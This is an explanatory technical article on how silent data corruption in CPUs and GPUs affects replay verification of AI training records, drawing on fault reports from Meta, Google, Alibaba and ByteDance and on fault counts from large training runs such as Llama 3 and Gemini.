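# Silent Hardware Faults and the Replay Verification of AI Training Runs

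## Why an honest replay can fail to match

Replay verification is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps a record of the data, code and settings, along with copies of the model saved during training. A verifier loads one of those copies, reruns the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next copy in the record. Researchers have proposed the method for customers who pay someone else to train a model, for regulators, and for governments checking each other's compliance with an international agreement.

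If the two results agree, the verifier has evidence that the trainer did what the record describes. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the trainer may have falsified the record or a chip may have computed a wrong number without any sign of an error. Any one processor does this rarely, but a large training run keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks or months. At that scale, rare errors become a practical problem for honest trainers and their auditors.

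### The record and its replay

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step the network first processes a batch of examples, and a loss function condenses its errors into a single number. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally an update rule moves the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write this in slightly simplified form as

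$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

where $W_i$ stands for the weights before step $i$, $X_i$ for the batch, $f_{W_i}$ for the network with those weights, $L$ for the loss, $g_i$ for the gradient and $u$ for the update rule. The rule draws on earlier gradients as well as the current one, because common optimizers keep running averages of them. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, therefore has to contain the optimizer's averages along with the weights. From the weights alone nobody could continue the run exactly.

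Trainers divide this work among many GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, and usually combine several ways of dividing it. Data parallelism gives several copies of the model different parts of the batch and combines their gradients before the update. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across several GPUs. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one to the next.

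Trainers routinely save checkpoints, and they can turn these into evidence by committing to each one as the run proceeds. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short string, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string. A trainer who gives the verifier a checkpoint's hash early keeps the weights secret but cannot swap in another checkpoint later without the verifier noticing. Such a hash is called a commitment, and the training between two consecutive committed checkpoints is called a segment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea for governments, in which firmware on the chips would log snapshots of the weights and the trainer would have to produce a training transcript that reproduces those snapshots when someone retrains from it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*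 (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each node above the bottom row is a hash of the nodes beneath it, so the single hash at the top commits the trainer to every checkpoint.

To replay a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint that opens it, feeds the same data in the same order through the same code, and arrives at its own version of the closing checkpoint. Where healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit the same result every time, comparing two hashes settles the matter. Otherwise the verifier needs the weights themselves and a rule for how much difference to accept. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this test:

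$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\|_2 + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's result. The fraction measures the distance between $\hat{W}_i$ and $W_i$ relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. For an honest segment, it should stay below the tolerance $\epsilon$ in all but a small share of replays. A larger tolerance rejects fewer honest trainers but accepts more forgeries.

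Verifiers would replay a sample of segments, which Baker and colleagues propose drawing at random. Replaying the entire run is possible in principle, but Choi and colleagues rule it out as a routine measure because a government that did it would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training.

### Silent data corruption

Few hardware faults reach a training record unnoticed. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study from NVIDIA and two universities, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) classify the outcomes of faults using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct, and corrected if protective circuits detect and repair the error. If the circuits detect an error but cannot repair it, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error, and the program typically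 stops. In silent data corruption (SDC), the hardware produces a wrong result and raises no error signal. A crash is also visible, so the operator knows to go back to the last good checkpoint, whereas after SDC, training continues from the wrong value.

Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, objects on the blog Computer Architecture Today to phrases such as "SDC detection", because silent data corruption (SDC) is no longer silent once something has detected it. Most of the literature still uses the phrase for software checks that find an error the hardware missed.

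Data-center processors protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to stored data, typically eight for every 64 bits. When the hardware reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits. If one bit has flipped, the check bits show which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two have flipped, the hardware can report the error but not correct it. This works because memory only has to return what it received, whereas an arithmetic unit produces a new number, so there is nothing to compare it with. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 43, the memory stores 43 with valid check bits, and ECC detects no error when the hardware reads it back.

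The general way to protect against arithmetic errors is to repeat the computation. Tung and colleagues note that detecting errors this way requires computing everything twice, and correcting them requires computing it three times. Few would do this for a run that already occupies thousands of GPUs, so much of the logic has no such protection. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at the technology company ByteDance, found no correlation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent corruptions, so a clean memory log is not evidence that the arithmetic was right.

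The underlying fault may be transient or lasting. A transient fault is a one-off error on healthy hardware. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes, for example, how a high-energy particle from cosmic radiation flips a bit. If the fault occurs during a calculation, the next calculation on the same circuit is correct, and *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that no trace of the error then remains in the hardware. A defective device has a lasting physical fault. The cause may be a manufacturing flaw that testing missed, wear, or, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), aggressive voltage and frequency settings.

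A lasting fault need not cause an error every time. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another study from ByteDance, reports that in every incident the same work on the same faulty GPU sometimes gave the correct result. A defective device's occurrence rate is the share of repeated runs of one workload that give a wrong result. When this rate is low, the device looks much like a healthy one that suffered a single particle strike.

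Lasting faults seem to be a larger problem in training than transient ones. Lei and colleagues traced every corruption they detected to a lasting fault, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most of their incidents to defective devices. The second result is somewhat biased towards lasting faults, because Zheng and colleagues confirm a suspect GPU by repeating the work until the error returns, and a transient fault cannot pass that test.

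### Four explanations of a mismatch

Ordinary numerical variation can cause a mismatch even when both runs were computed correctly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions affects the sum. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and −0.1 last gives about 0.200000018. A GPU adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how it splits the work and which part finishes first. The order can also change when numbers are added across machines. Zheng and colleagues report that a failed network card can lead the communication software to combine the gradients in a different order. These tiny differences then carry over into later training steps.

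A software bug can also make two runs of the same code diverge. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a thousand GPUs in which one routine had a race condition, meaning that its result depended on which of several parallel operations finished first. The bug altered a few rows of a table of weights, and only when rare patterns appeared in the input. The first alert came after more than 3,000 steps, and expert engineers then spent five days on experiments without progress. A replay of those steps might well differ from the original. A bug causes a mismatch only if its effect varies between runs, as here, or if only one side used the software version that contains it. If the code makes the same mistake every time, the replay makes it too and the results match.

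A third possible cause is a hardware fault, in either the trainer's hardware or the verifier's. The comparison shows that the two results differ but not which one is wrong, so a defective device in the verifier's cluster can put an honest trainer under suspicion.

Finally, the record may be false. The trainer may have trained on undeclared data, left out declared data, or invented a checkpoint.

Deterministic training removes numerical variation from this list by setting up the run so that healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit the same result each time. Training still involves random choices, such as the order of the data, but the trainer records the seeds that generate them so that a replay can repeat them. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues also switch off the automatic selection of GPU routines, rewrite routines whose result depends on timing, and fix the order in which machines combine their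 numbers. They measured a change of less than 0.01 percent in the time per step. In 2023 Choi and colleagues treated hardware noise as irreducible and wrote that no two training runs end with exactly the same weights. The practice at ByteDance has made that view outdated for a trainer who controls the software and uses one type of GPU.

An honest replay matches only under strict conditions. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings switched on, and the results still diverged. The number of GPUs also matters, because the software chooses different routines and splits the model differently at different scales. When Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 and 128 GPUs, changing the scale moved the loss more than a faulty GPU did. A verifier with a small cluster of a different chip cannot expect matching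 bits from an honest trainer unless the protocol explicitly handles these differences.

When the conditions hold, a mismatch means that the two sides did not carry out the same computation. The deterministic settings fix the order of operations, but they cannot correct a faulty circuit, stop a trainer from running something else, or remove an undiscovered race condition. Zhou and colleagues make use of this by fixing the harmless sources of variation and treating any remaining variation as a sign of a bug.

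Accepting results that agree within a tolerance is a weaker check than requiring an exact match, because no single threshold suits every number in a model. Zhou and colleagues note that a difference of one in ten thousand may be acceptable in a model's raw output scores but may indicate a serious bug when it appears in a constant that the model uses to rescale other values. A tolerance wide enough for ordinary variation can also hide a small hardware fault, in which case the honest trainer avoids an accusation but the error stays in the model.

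### One fault in a segmented record

Suppose an honest trainer uses deterministic training and commits to a checkpoint at the end of every segment. During segment 7, one GPU returns a wrong product. GPUs that share a layer with the faulty one receive its output, later pipeline stages use it, and every copy of the model takes in part of the error when the copies combine their gradients. In the race-condition case that Zhou and colleagues describe, the corruption began on a single GPU, but most of the GPUs held wrong values by the time the loss visibly changed. The checkpoint at the end of segment 7 is therefore corrupted, and the trainer unknowingly commits to it.

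In the table, C6 is the checkpoint at the end of segment 6, and so on. A star marks a checkpoint that contains the fault or descends from it.

| | Segment 6 | Segment 7 | Segment 8 | Segment 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's recorded result | C6 | C7* | C8* | C9* |
| Replay of that segment alone | C6 | C7 | C8* | C9* |
| Replay of the whole run from its first step | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 |

A verifier who replays segment 7 starts from C6, which is sound, and arrives at C7. The record holds C7*, so the replay fails. For segment 8, the verifier starts from the recorded checkpoint, C7*. The trainer's hardware worked properly throughout that segment, so the trainer and verifier perform the same correct steps from the same corrupted checkpoint, and both reach C8*. The replay matches, as do the replays of all later segments. One fault therefore causes only one segment to fail, however long the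 run continues. A match at segment 8 shows only that the trainer computed the segment correctly from its starting point, not that the starting point was sound.

This depends on the checkpoint holding everything the run carried forward. For example, a fault might corrupt one copy of the model after the copies have combined their gradients, leaving that copy with different weights from the others. If the trainer saved only a healthy copy but continued with all of them, the replay of segment 8 would start from a state the real run never had, and segment 8 would fail as well.

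A verifier that replays the whole run never loads C7*. It starts segment 8 from its own C7, reaches C8 where the record has C8*, and disagrees with the trainer at every checkpoint from there to the end. A single wrong product early in the run can therefore make nearly the whole record fail to match. The auditor in the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues retrains the model in this way and builds its own Merkle tree. If the top hashes differ, the two parties use binary search down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. In this example the search ends at segment 7. It would not reveal a second fault in segment 30, because the two runs have already diverged by then. Replaying segment 30 from the recorded checkpoint at its start would reveal that fault.

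If the verifier's hardware had produced the wrong product instead, the record would hold the correct C7, and another replay of segment 7 on healthy GPUs would match it. More replays cannot distinguish a fault in the trainer's hardware from a false record. If a trainer slipped undeclared data into segment 7 and then trained honestly from the resulting checkpoint, segment 7 would fail on every healthy machine and the segments before and after it would match, just as they would if the trainer's GPU had been faulty.

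## CPUs that compute wrong results: reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba

Most of the early public evidence that chips silently miscompute came from CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. A server CPU contains many cores, each executing its own instructions, and a defect may affect only one of them. Such defects are rare, so the reports came from companies that run hundreds of thousands of machines. Engineers at Meta and Google each published an account in 2021. In 2023, researchers working with Alibaba's cloud division reported tests of more than a million processors.

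### The missing files at Meta

Meta's data-querying system keeps files compressed and unpacks them when a job needs them. Before unpacking a file, the software computed its size and skipped the file if the result was zero. Some jobs began to lose files that were not empty because the calculation had returned zero for them, which left gaps in the database that relied on those files. In a paper introduced by Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), the company's engineers traced the loss to one processor core.

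The job ran on Spark, a system that spreads a computation over many machines, and it failed only occasionally. The engineers reproduced the failure on a single machine, where it still looked random when many threads ran at once but became repeatable when they cut the job down to one thread. Core 59 of that machine gave wrong answers when it raised 1.1 to certain powers and rounded down to a whole number. It returned 0 instead of 156 for the 53rd power and 32,809 instead of 26,854 for the 107th, but it correctly returned 142 for the 52nd.

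The engineers still had to find which instructions were at fault. The program was in Scala, a language whose code becomes machine instructions only while the program runs, so they had no fixed list of instructions to inspect. They produced an equivalent program of about 430,000 lines in assembly, the readable form of machine instructions. They then removed whatever the error did not depend on, until 60 lines remained that still gave the wrong result on core 59. After Meta added this short program to its routine checks, more machines failed it.

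A faulty processor can pass a hardware test. A test of this core that happened to use 52 would have passed, even though the core fails with 53. Replaying the original job is a better test in this respect, because it runs the same instructions on the original values.

### Google's mercurial cores

At Google, a large data-analysis pipeline began to give wrong answers after a change to a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rarely used instructions more heavily, and a small number of cores executed those instructions wrongly. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described the problem in *Cores that don't count* (2021), which calls such cores "mercurial". The paper warns that small code changes can cause large shifts in reliability, because the defect may be in one component of the processor and do no harm until a program uses that component.

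Google's engineers report a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Each machine has many cores, so the share of all cores that are faulty is far smaller than this ratio.

In one storage system, a fault disrupted garbage collection, which frees space by deleting unused data, and the system deleted data still in use. A corrupted database index made some queries return wrong results depending on which copy of the database answered them. In another case, text strings repeatedly had a flipped bit at the same position, a pattern engineers considered unlikely to come from a programming error.

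### The encryption error that cancelled itself

Google's most instructive example for replay involved AES, a widely used encryption standard. One core encrypted data incorrectly, in the same way every time. That core could decrypt the data and recover the original text, but any other core produced gibberish.

A simple way for this to happen is an error in the key material. In some uses of AES, the processor derives a string of bits from the key and combines it with the message by exclusive or (⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same string twice restores the message. Let $m$ be the message, $k$ the correct string and $k'$ the wrong string that the faulty core always derives. The core then produces

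$$c' = m \oplus k'$$

and the two attempts at decryption give

$$\text{same core: } c' \oplus k' = m, \qquad \text{healthy core: } c' \oplus k = m \oplus k' \oplus k \neq m.$$

With $m = 1010$, $k = 0110$ and $k' = 0111$, the faulty core writes 1101. The same core turns 1101 back into 1010, but a healthy core turns it into 1011.

A programmer who tested the encryption by decrypting the output on the same core would have concluded that it worked. A trainer could make the same mistake after a failed replay by rerunning the disputed segment on the original GPUs. If the rerun produces the recorded checkpoint again, the result is repeatable on that hardware, but a fault as consistent as Google's would repeat too. To detect such a fault, the trainer has to rerun the segment on a different device. If the original GPUs give a different result the second time, under deterministic settings and from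 the same starting state, the trainer has good reason to suspect the hardware or an undiscovered software bug.

Some encryption faults are less consistent. Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, describes a case that began around April 2024, when it could no longer decrypt a small percentage of its encrypted keys. The company eventually traced the problem to a single instruction that sometimes returned a wrong answer on one cloud virtual machine. Failed authentication tags revealed the problem, because Rubrik's form of AES attaches a tag to each message, whereas ordinary arithmetic has no such check.

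### Alibaba's tests of a million processors

Meta and Google gave examples and approximate frequencies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a measured rate in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. They tested over one million CPUs in 28 Alibaba data centers across 14 countries over 32 months. All the CPUs came from one manufacturer, which also provided the test software. The software's 633 test programs imitate cloud workloads, and most exercise one feature of the processor, such as floating-point arithmetic or the links between cores. The researchers ran all the programs in sequence, for the same amount of time each.

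Alibaba tests each CPU three times before it enters service and at regular intervals afterwards. The table shows how many CPUs per 10,000 were found faulty at each stage.

| Stage of testing | Faulty CPUs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data center | 0.18 |
| After installation of the system for production | 2.306 |
| Regular tests during production | 0.348 |
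| Total | 3.61 |

The total is about one CPU in 2,800 over the whole testing period, not per year. The manufacturer confirmed that every processor in the count was faulty, which reduces the risk that a memory error or software bug was counted as a CPU fault.

The line of the table that matters for an audit depends on how carefully the trainer tests its CPUs. Alibaba caught about 90 percent of the faulty CPUs it found before they did any production work, and regular tests later found faults in about one in 29,000 CPUs. An operator that skipped the early tests would also put that 90 percent into service. Even at Alibaba, some faults got past every test and affected customers' services, so the true number of faulty CPUs is higher than the table shows.

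The rate also varied more than a hundredfold between processor designs. Wang and colleagues found between 0.082 and 9.29 faulty processors per 10,000 across nine generations of CPU, and newer designs did not consistently have lower rates. One design's rate therefore does not reliably predict another's, even when both come from the same manufacturer.

In about half of the faulty processors, only one core was defective. In the other half, every core was affected, sometimes in the same component, and error frequencies differed by several orders of magnitude between cores. Repeating a calculation on another core of the same processor is therefore a weaker check than repeating it on a different processor.

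### Which calculations fail, and when

Of the 27 faulty processors the researchers kept for closer study, 19 computed wrong values and the other eight had faults in the mechanisms that keep data consistent when several threads share it. The affected features were integer and logic operations, vector operations (which process several numbers at once), floating-point arithmetic, cache coherency and transactional memory. Wang and colleagues caution that these may not be the most fragile features. A fault elsewhere in the processor may crash the machine, so it wouldn't count as silent.

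On one processor, the faulty instruction was a vector operation that multiplies and adds in one step, and the fault affected matrix calculations. On two others, the faulty instruction was probably one that computes the arctangent, because every test that used it could produce errors and all other tests passed.

Checksums and hashes were also among the affected workloads. A checksum is a short summary that lets software detect damaged data. One Alibaba CPU intermittently miscalculated checksums, so a storage application reported intact data as damaged, and engineers needed weeks to find the cause. The same kind of fault could corrupt a training record even when the training itself is correct. If a defective CPU miscalculates the hash of a correct checkpoint, the commitment will be wrong, and the trainer will later appear to have swapped the checkpoint. Hashing the stored checkpoint again on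 another machine would reveal the mismatch, but not whether the file or the original hash was wrong. In this case, replaying the training segment could show that the hash was wrong, because the replay would reproduce the stored checkpoint bit for bit.

Most errors in floating-point numbers were small because the flipped bits were mostly in the fraction, which holds the number's digits, rather than in the sign or the exponent, which sets its scale. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9 percent of the errors changed the result by less than 0.02 percent. For 32-bit numbers, about 80 percent of the errors changed it by less than 5 percent. Errors in integers were often larger, with 40.2 percent of those in 32-bit integers exceeding 100 percent. A tolerance in the replay comparison can hide small floating-point errors.

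The flipped bits also tended to recur in fixed positions for a given processor and test, much as they did in the corrupted strings at Google. Such patterns can help identify a defective device, but they differ in detail between kinds of chip. In simulations of faults in an NVIDIA GPU, Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips never made up more than 40 percent of the corrupted values they analyzed for flipped bits. They contrast this with 72 to 98 percent in Alibaba's CPU data.

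A faulty processor's error rate depended heavily on its workload. Across combinations of processor and test, the rate ranged from 0.01 to hundreds of errors per minute, and it exceeded one per minute in about half of them. One defective instruction appeared in seven tests but caused errors in only two, which used it several orders of magnitude more often than the other five.

Temperature mattered as well, even within the range the manufacturer allows. On six of the 27 processors, the logarithm of the error frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the core's temperature:

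$$\log_{10} f(T) \approx a + bT$$

Here $f$ is the number of errors per minute, $T$ is the temperature, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the processor and test. Each additional degree multiplies the error frequency by $10^b$. Some faults also appeared only above a threshold temperature. One test on one processor failed only above 59 °C, and several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. The processor idled at about 45 °C.

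One defective core made errors only when the other cores were busy, which surprised the researchers because the cores did not share the defective component. They did share cooling, so the defective core ran hotter when the others were busy. On another processor, a test failed only if a more demanding test had run just before it and left the chip warm. In a separate experiment, the researchers held the temperature nearly constant and still saw more errors under heavier use, so heat was not the whole explanation.

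An operator who takes a suspect machine out of service and tests it after it has cooled may therefore find no fault. A trainer who blames a hardware fault for a failed replay may be telling the truth even if they can't reproduce the fault on request.

### How Meta searches its fleet

Meta has built several tools to find such machines. Meta (2022) compared two of them after more than three years of use. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production, for instance during repairs or firmware upgrades. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work. In Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, Meta's Harish Dixit said that tests in production would find 70 percent of corruptions within 15 days. The rest required the longer tests on idle machines, which each machine then received about once every six months.

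By 2025, Fleetscanner was covering the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple in days, according to Meta (2025). A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores where application exceptions cluster, without running tests. Meta says it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41 percent. Because it depends on exceptions, it seems less suited to detecting a core whose errors all produce plausible numbers.

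Repeated testing is necessary because a processor can pass for months and then begin to fail as it wears out. A processor that passes a scan before a long training run may therefore be faulty by the end of it. If a scan after the run finds a fault, it may still be unclear when the fault began.

Meta also estimates that silent data corruptions now occur at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with an earlier figure of one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. The company attributes the increase to the greater density of silicon in accelerators, which are specialized chips such as GPUs. This may not explain the difference, because Meta's engineers were already using the one-in-a-thousand figure in 2022 for silicon devices in general, and the one-in-a-million figure came from models of cosmic-ray errors. The two figures cover different causes of error, so the gap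 between them does not mean that the same hardware became a thousand times less reliable.

### Which rates can be compared

The published rates differ in what they count, and only Alibaba's comes with a stated period.

| Source | Faults counted | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | A few cores | Several thousand machines | Not stated |
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds of CPUs | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Not stated |
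| Wang and colleagues, Alibaba | 3.61 CPUs | 10,000 CPUs | 32 months |
| Meta, 2025 | About one fault | 1,000 devices | Not stated |

The first three rows agree in order of magnitude. If every Alibaba server held two CPUs, 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000 would mean about seven affected machines per 10,000, which is close to Google's and Meta's rough figures. A more precise comparison would require knowing how many processors each machine contained and how long the companies had been testing. Meta's later estimate is harder to compare because "devices" may include accelerators and other chips besides CPUs, and it is not a measured failure rate for GPUs.

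All these rates are well above chipmakers' commercial target, which Computer Architecture Today gives as 100 defective parts per million. Alibaba's rate is 361 per million, and Meta's is about 1,000.

Newer work suggests that the older tests missed many defective machines. *ITHICA* (2026), by Ioanna Vavelidou and colleagues, introduces a method that turns ordinary programs into hardware tests and identifies the instructions that fail. The researchers applied it to a large data-center operator's test programs, among other software, and ran the resulting tests on more than 3,000 CPU servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) reports that the added checks found 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks did in the same tests. This result compares two ways of checking and doesn't measure the defect rate of a whole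 fleet, so it can't replace Alibaba's figure, but it suggests treating that figure as a minimum.

An auditor who knew the exact share of defective processors still could not work out how many segments of an honest run should fail, because defective processors can produce errors at very different rates. A faulty CPU running continuously makes about 14 errors a day at 0.01 errors per minute and 144,000 at 100 per minute, and in either case it is one defective device in the table above.

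## Llama 3 and Gemini: faults counted during large training runs

Meta and Google have published figures on silent faults in their own training runs, which are more useful to an auditor than the share of defective chips. Meta counted how often a silent fault stopped the training of Llama 3. Google reported how many training steps it repeated for Gemini 2.5 because it suspected a fault, and how often the suspicion was right. Both companies' figures cover only cases where something looked wrong, so they leave out faults that nobody noticed.

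### Six incidents in 54 days

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classifies the interruptions during 54 days of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for instance to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419, about one every three hours, were unexpected. The paper attributes six of the unexpected stops to silent data corruption (SDC).

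| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| All other causes | 36 | 8.6% |

The shares in this table are calculated from the counts. Meta's table gives 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, which does not match 148 out of 419, but its share for SDC is correct.

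If all 16,384 GPUs worked for the whole 54 days, the rate is

$$16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24 \approx 21.2 \text{ million GPU-hours}, \qquad \frac{21.2 \text{ million}}{6} \approx 3.5 \text{ million GPU-hours per incident.}$$

For a cluster of this size, that is one incident every nine days. Meta reports that the job spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Counting only 90 percent of the hours would change the rate to one incident per 3.2 million hours.

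The small number of incidents causes much more uncertainty than this. If they occurred independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one per 1.6 million GPU-hours to one per 10 million. Even this range may be too narrow, because one defective GPU can cause several incidents before the operator removes it.

### Interruptions and silent faults

Meta counted an incident only if the job stopped and Meta attributed the stop to SDC, so the table omits wrong values that left the job running. Some of the 148 GPUs listed as faulty may also have corrupted values before they failed visibly. The count of six could instead be too high, because Meta's researchers class SDC as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem, and some of the incidents may have had another cause.

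In 2025, looking back on Llama 3, Meta warned that accelerators may be less reliable than CPUs, partly because they give operators limited telemetry. Without an error signal from the chip, an operator must rely on signs in the training itself. A common sign is a value that is infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid operation such as dividing zero by zero. In GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, such values made up only 1.01 percent of about 600 million corrupted values. About half were zeros, which also occur in healthy training. A check for NaN and infinity may still catch more than one percent of faults, because one fault can corrupt many values and a single NaN is enough to reveal it.

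Operators also watch the loss. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct divergence. This is weak evidence that the arithmetic was sound. *TrainSDC* describes experiments that injected errors into the forward pass of two small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which parts of a text a model relates to each other, changed the final loss the most but barely disturbed the loss when they occurred.

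The Llama 3 rate is therefore best read as a minimum for silent faults in that run. ByteDance's continuous checks over 35 million GPU-hours come closer to counting the faults themselves.

### How Google repeats a suspicious step

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators it designed. In *Gemini* (2023), the company wrote that silent corruption was extremely rare but that it expected such an event to affect training "every week or two" at the scale of these models. Llama 3's six incidents in 54 days fall within that range. This does not show that TPUs and H100s are equally reliable, because a rate per chip-hour can't be calculated without the number of TPUs, and Google described the hardware for its largest model only as a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in several data centers. Google's figure is also an expectation rather than a count like Meta's.

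Google used deterministic replay for Gemini to isolate incorrect computations. It also scanned idle machines for silent faults and kept spare machines ready to take over. To recover from ordinary failures, it kept several copies of the model's state in memory and continued from an intact one, which was much faster than loading a checkpoint from storage. The copies help less against silent corruption, because a wrong gradient spreads to all of them.

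On earlier large runs, Google could spend many hours finding a machine with silent errors. It had to halt training during the search and then redo many steps that might have been corrupt. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) introduces a faster method, in which one program controls all the chips and monitors the training metrics. Google does not list these metrics, but the loss and gradient size are obvious candidates. When a metric looks suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step. Because the training is deterministic, the system can compare checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find where the two attempts diverged.

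Suppose, for example, that four chips hold successive groups of layers, and each passes its output to the next. Their checksums might look like this:

| Chip | First attempt | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5d | 5d |
| B | a1 | a1 |
| C | 3f | 88 |
| D | c7 | 12 |

The checksums for chips C and D both differ between the attempts, but D received its input from C, so C is the suspect. A checksum of the finished weights would reveal an error but not its source, because by then the error would have spread to other chips. If all the checksums had matched, the strange metric would probably have come from the training data or the model itself.

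Google reports that when a chip starts making intermittent errors, it identifies the chip within a few minutes and quickly excludes it from the job. Comparing the results of a repeated computation can also reveal a transient fault, but a repeat on the same chips would miss a fault that produces the same wrong result each time, like the one in Google's AES example.

During the training of Gemini 2.5, Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps because it suspected SDC. About 6 percent of these repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption. Multiplying the two shares gives

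$$0.0025 \times 0.06 = 0.00015,$$

or one step in about 6,700. In a run of a million steps, Google would repeat 2,500 and find corruption in 150 of them. Those 150 steps need not involve 150 defective chips. This share is also a minimum, since the system repeats a step only if its metrics look suspicious.

The other 94 percent of repeats were false alarms. If a trainer blames a failed replay on a hardware fault, a jump in the loss is therefore weak evidence. Checksums that differ between two attempts at the same step are much stronger evidence, barring a software bug.

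### Prometheus and other later reports

Other developers have since described similar precautions. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, published by the Chinese company Meituan in 2025, covers a run that took less than 30 days on tens of thousands of accelerators. Meituan checked for silent data corruption when the accelerators would otherwise have been idle. It also made all computation and communication deterministic, so that repeating any training step gave a bit-for-bit identical loss. Comparing losses is a weaker test than comparing checkpoints, because the loss is a single number and two slightly different sets of weights could produce the same one. Meituan gives the run's availability as 98.48 percent, but the number of silent faults can't be determined from that figure.

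Developers also define SDC differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) includes race conditions and numerical instability among the causes of SDC. A count using this definition would include software bugs, many of which would not indicate a defective chip.

In October 2026, Meta published reliability figures for Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000. More than 85 percent of pre-training time was productive, as was more than 90 percent of the time in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for its outputs.

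These figures describe interruptions, and the comparable Llama 3 figure comes from all 419 unexpected stops:

$$\frac{21.2 \text{ million}}{419} \approx 51{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours per interruption.}$$

The two clusters thus stopped at similar rates per GPU-hour, although Prometheus uses newer GPUs and connects them in larger groups. Llama 3 had about 70 times as many interruptions overall as SDC incidents. The Prometheus averages do not show whether the same ratio holds there.

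According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, and Meta cut this to about 11 within a year. Almost any fault that forces the job to stop and return to the last good checkpoint counts as an interruption. Eleven a day on 8,000 GPUs is about one per 17,500 GPU-hours, while Lee and colleagues report one per 47,000 GPU-hours for the Muse Wonder runs. The two figures presumably cover different periods or count different events.

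A 99 percent fall in interruptions does not imply a similar fall in silent faults. Part of Meta's work was monitoring and stress-testing the connections between GPUs, where poor signals repeatedly forced the links to recover. This work keeps a job running but does not correct a faulty arithmetic unit. An operator who checked the arithmetic more strictly might even see more interruptions, because the job would stop for errors that used to go unnoticed.

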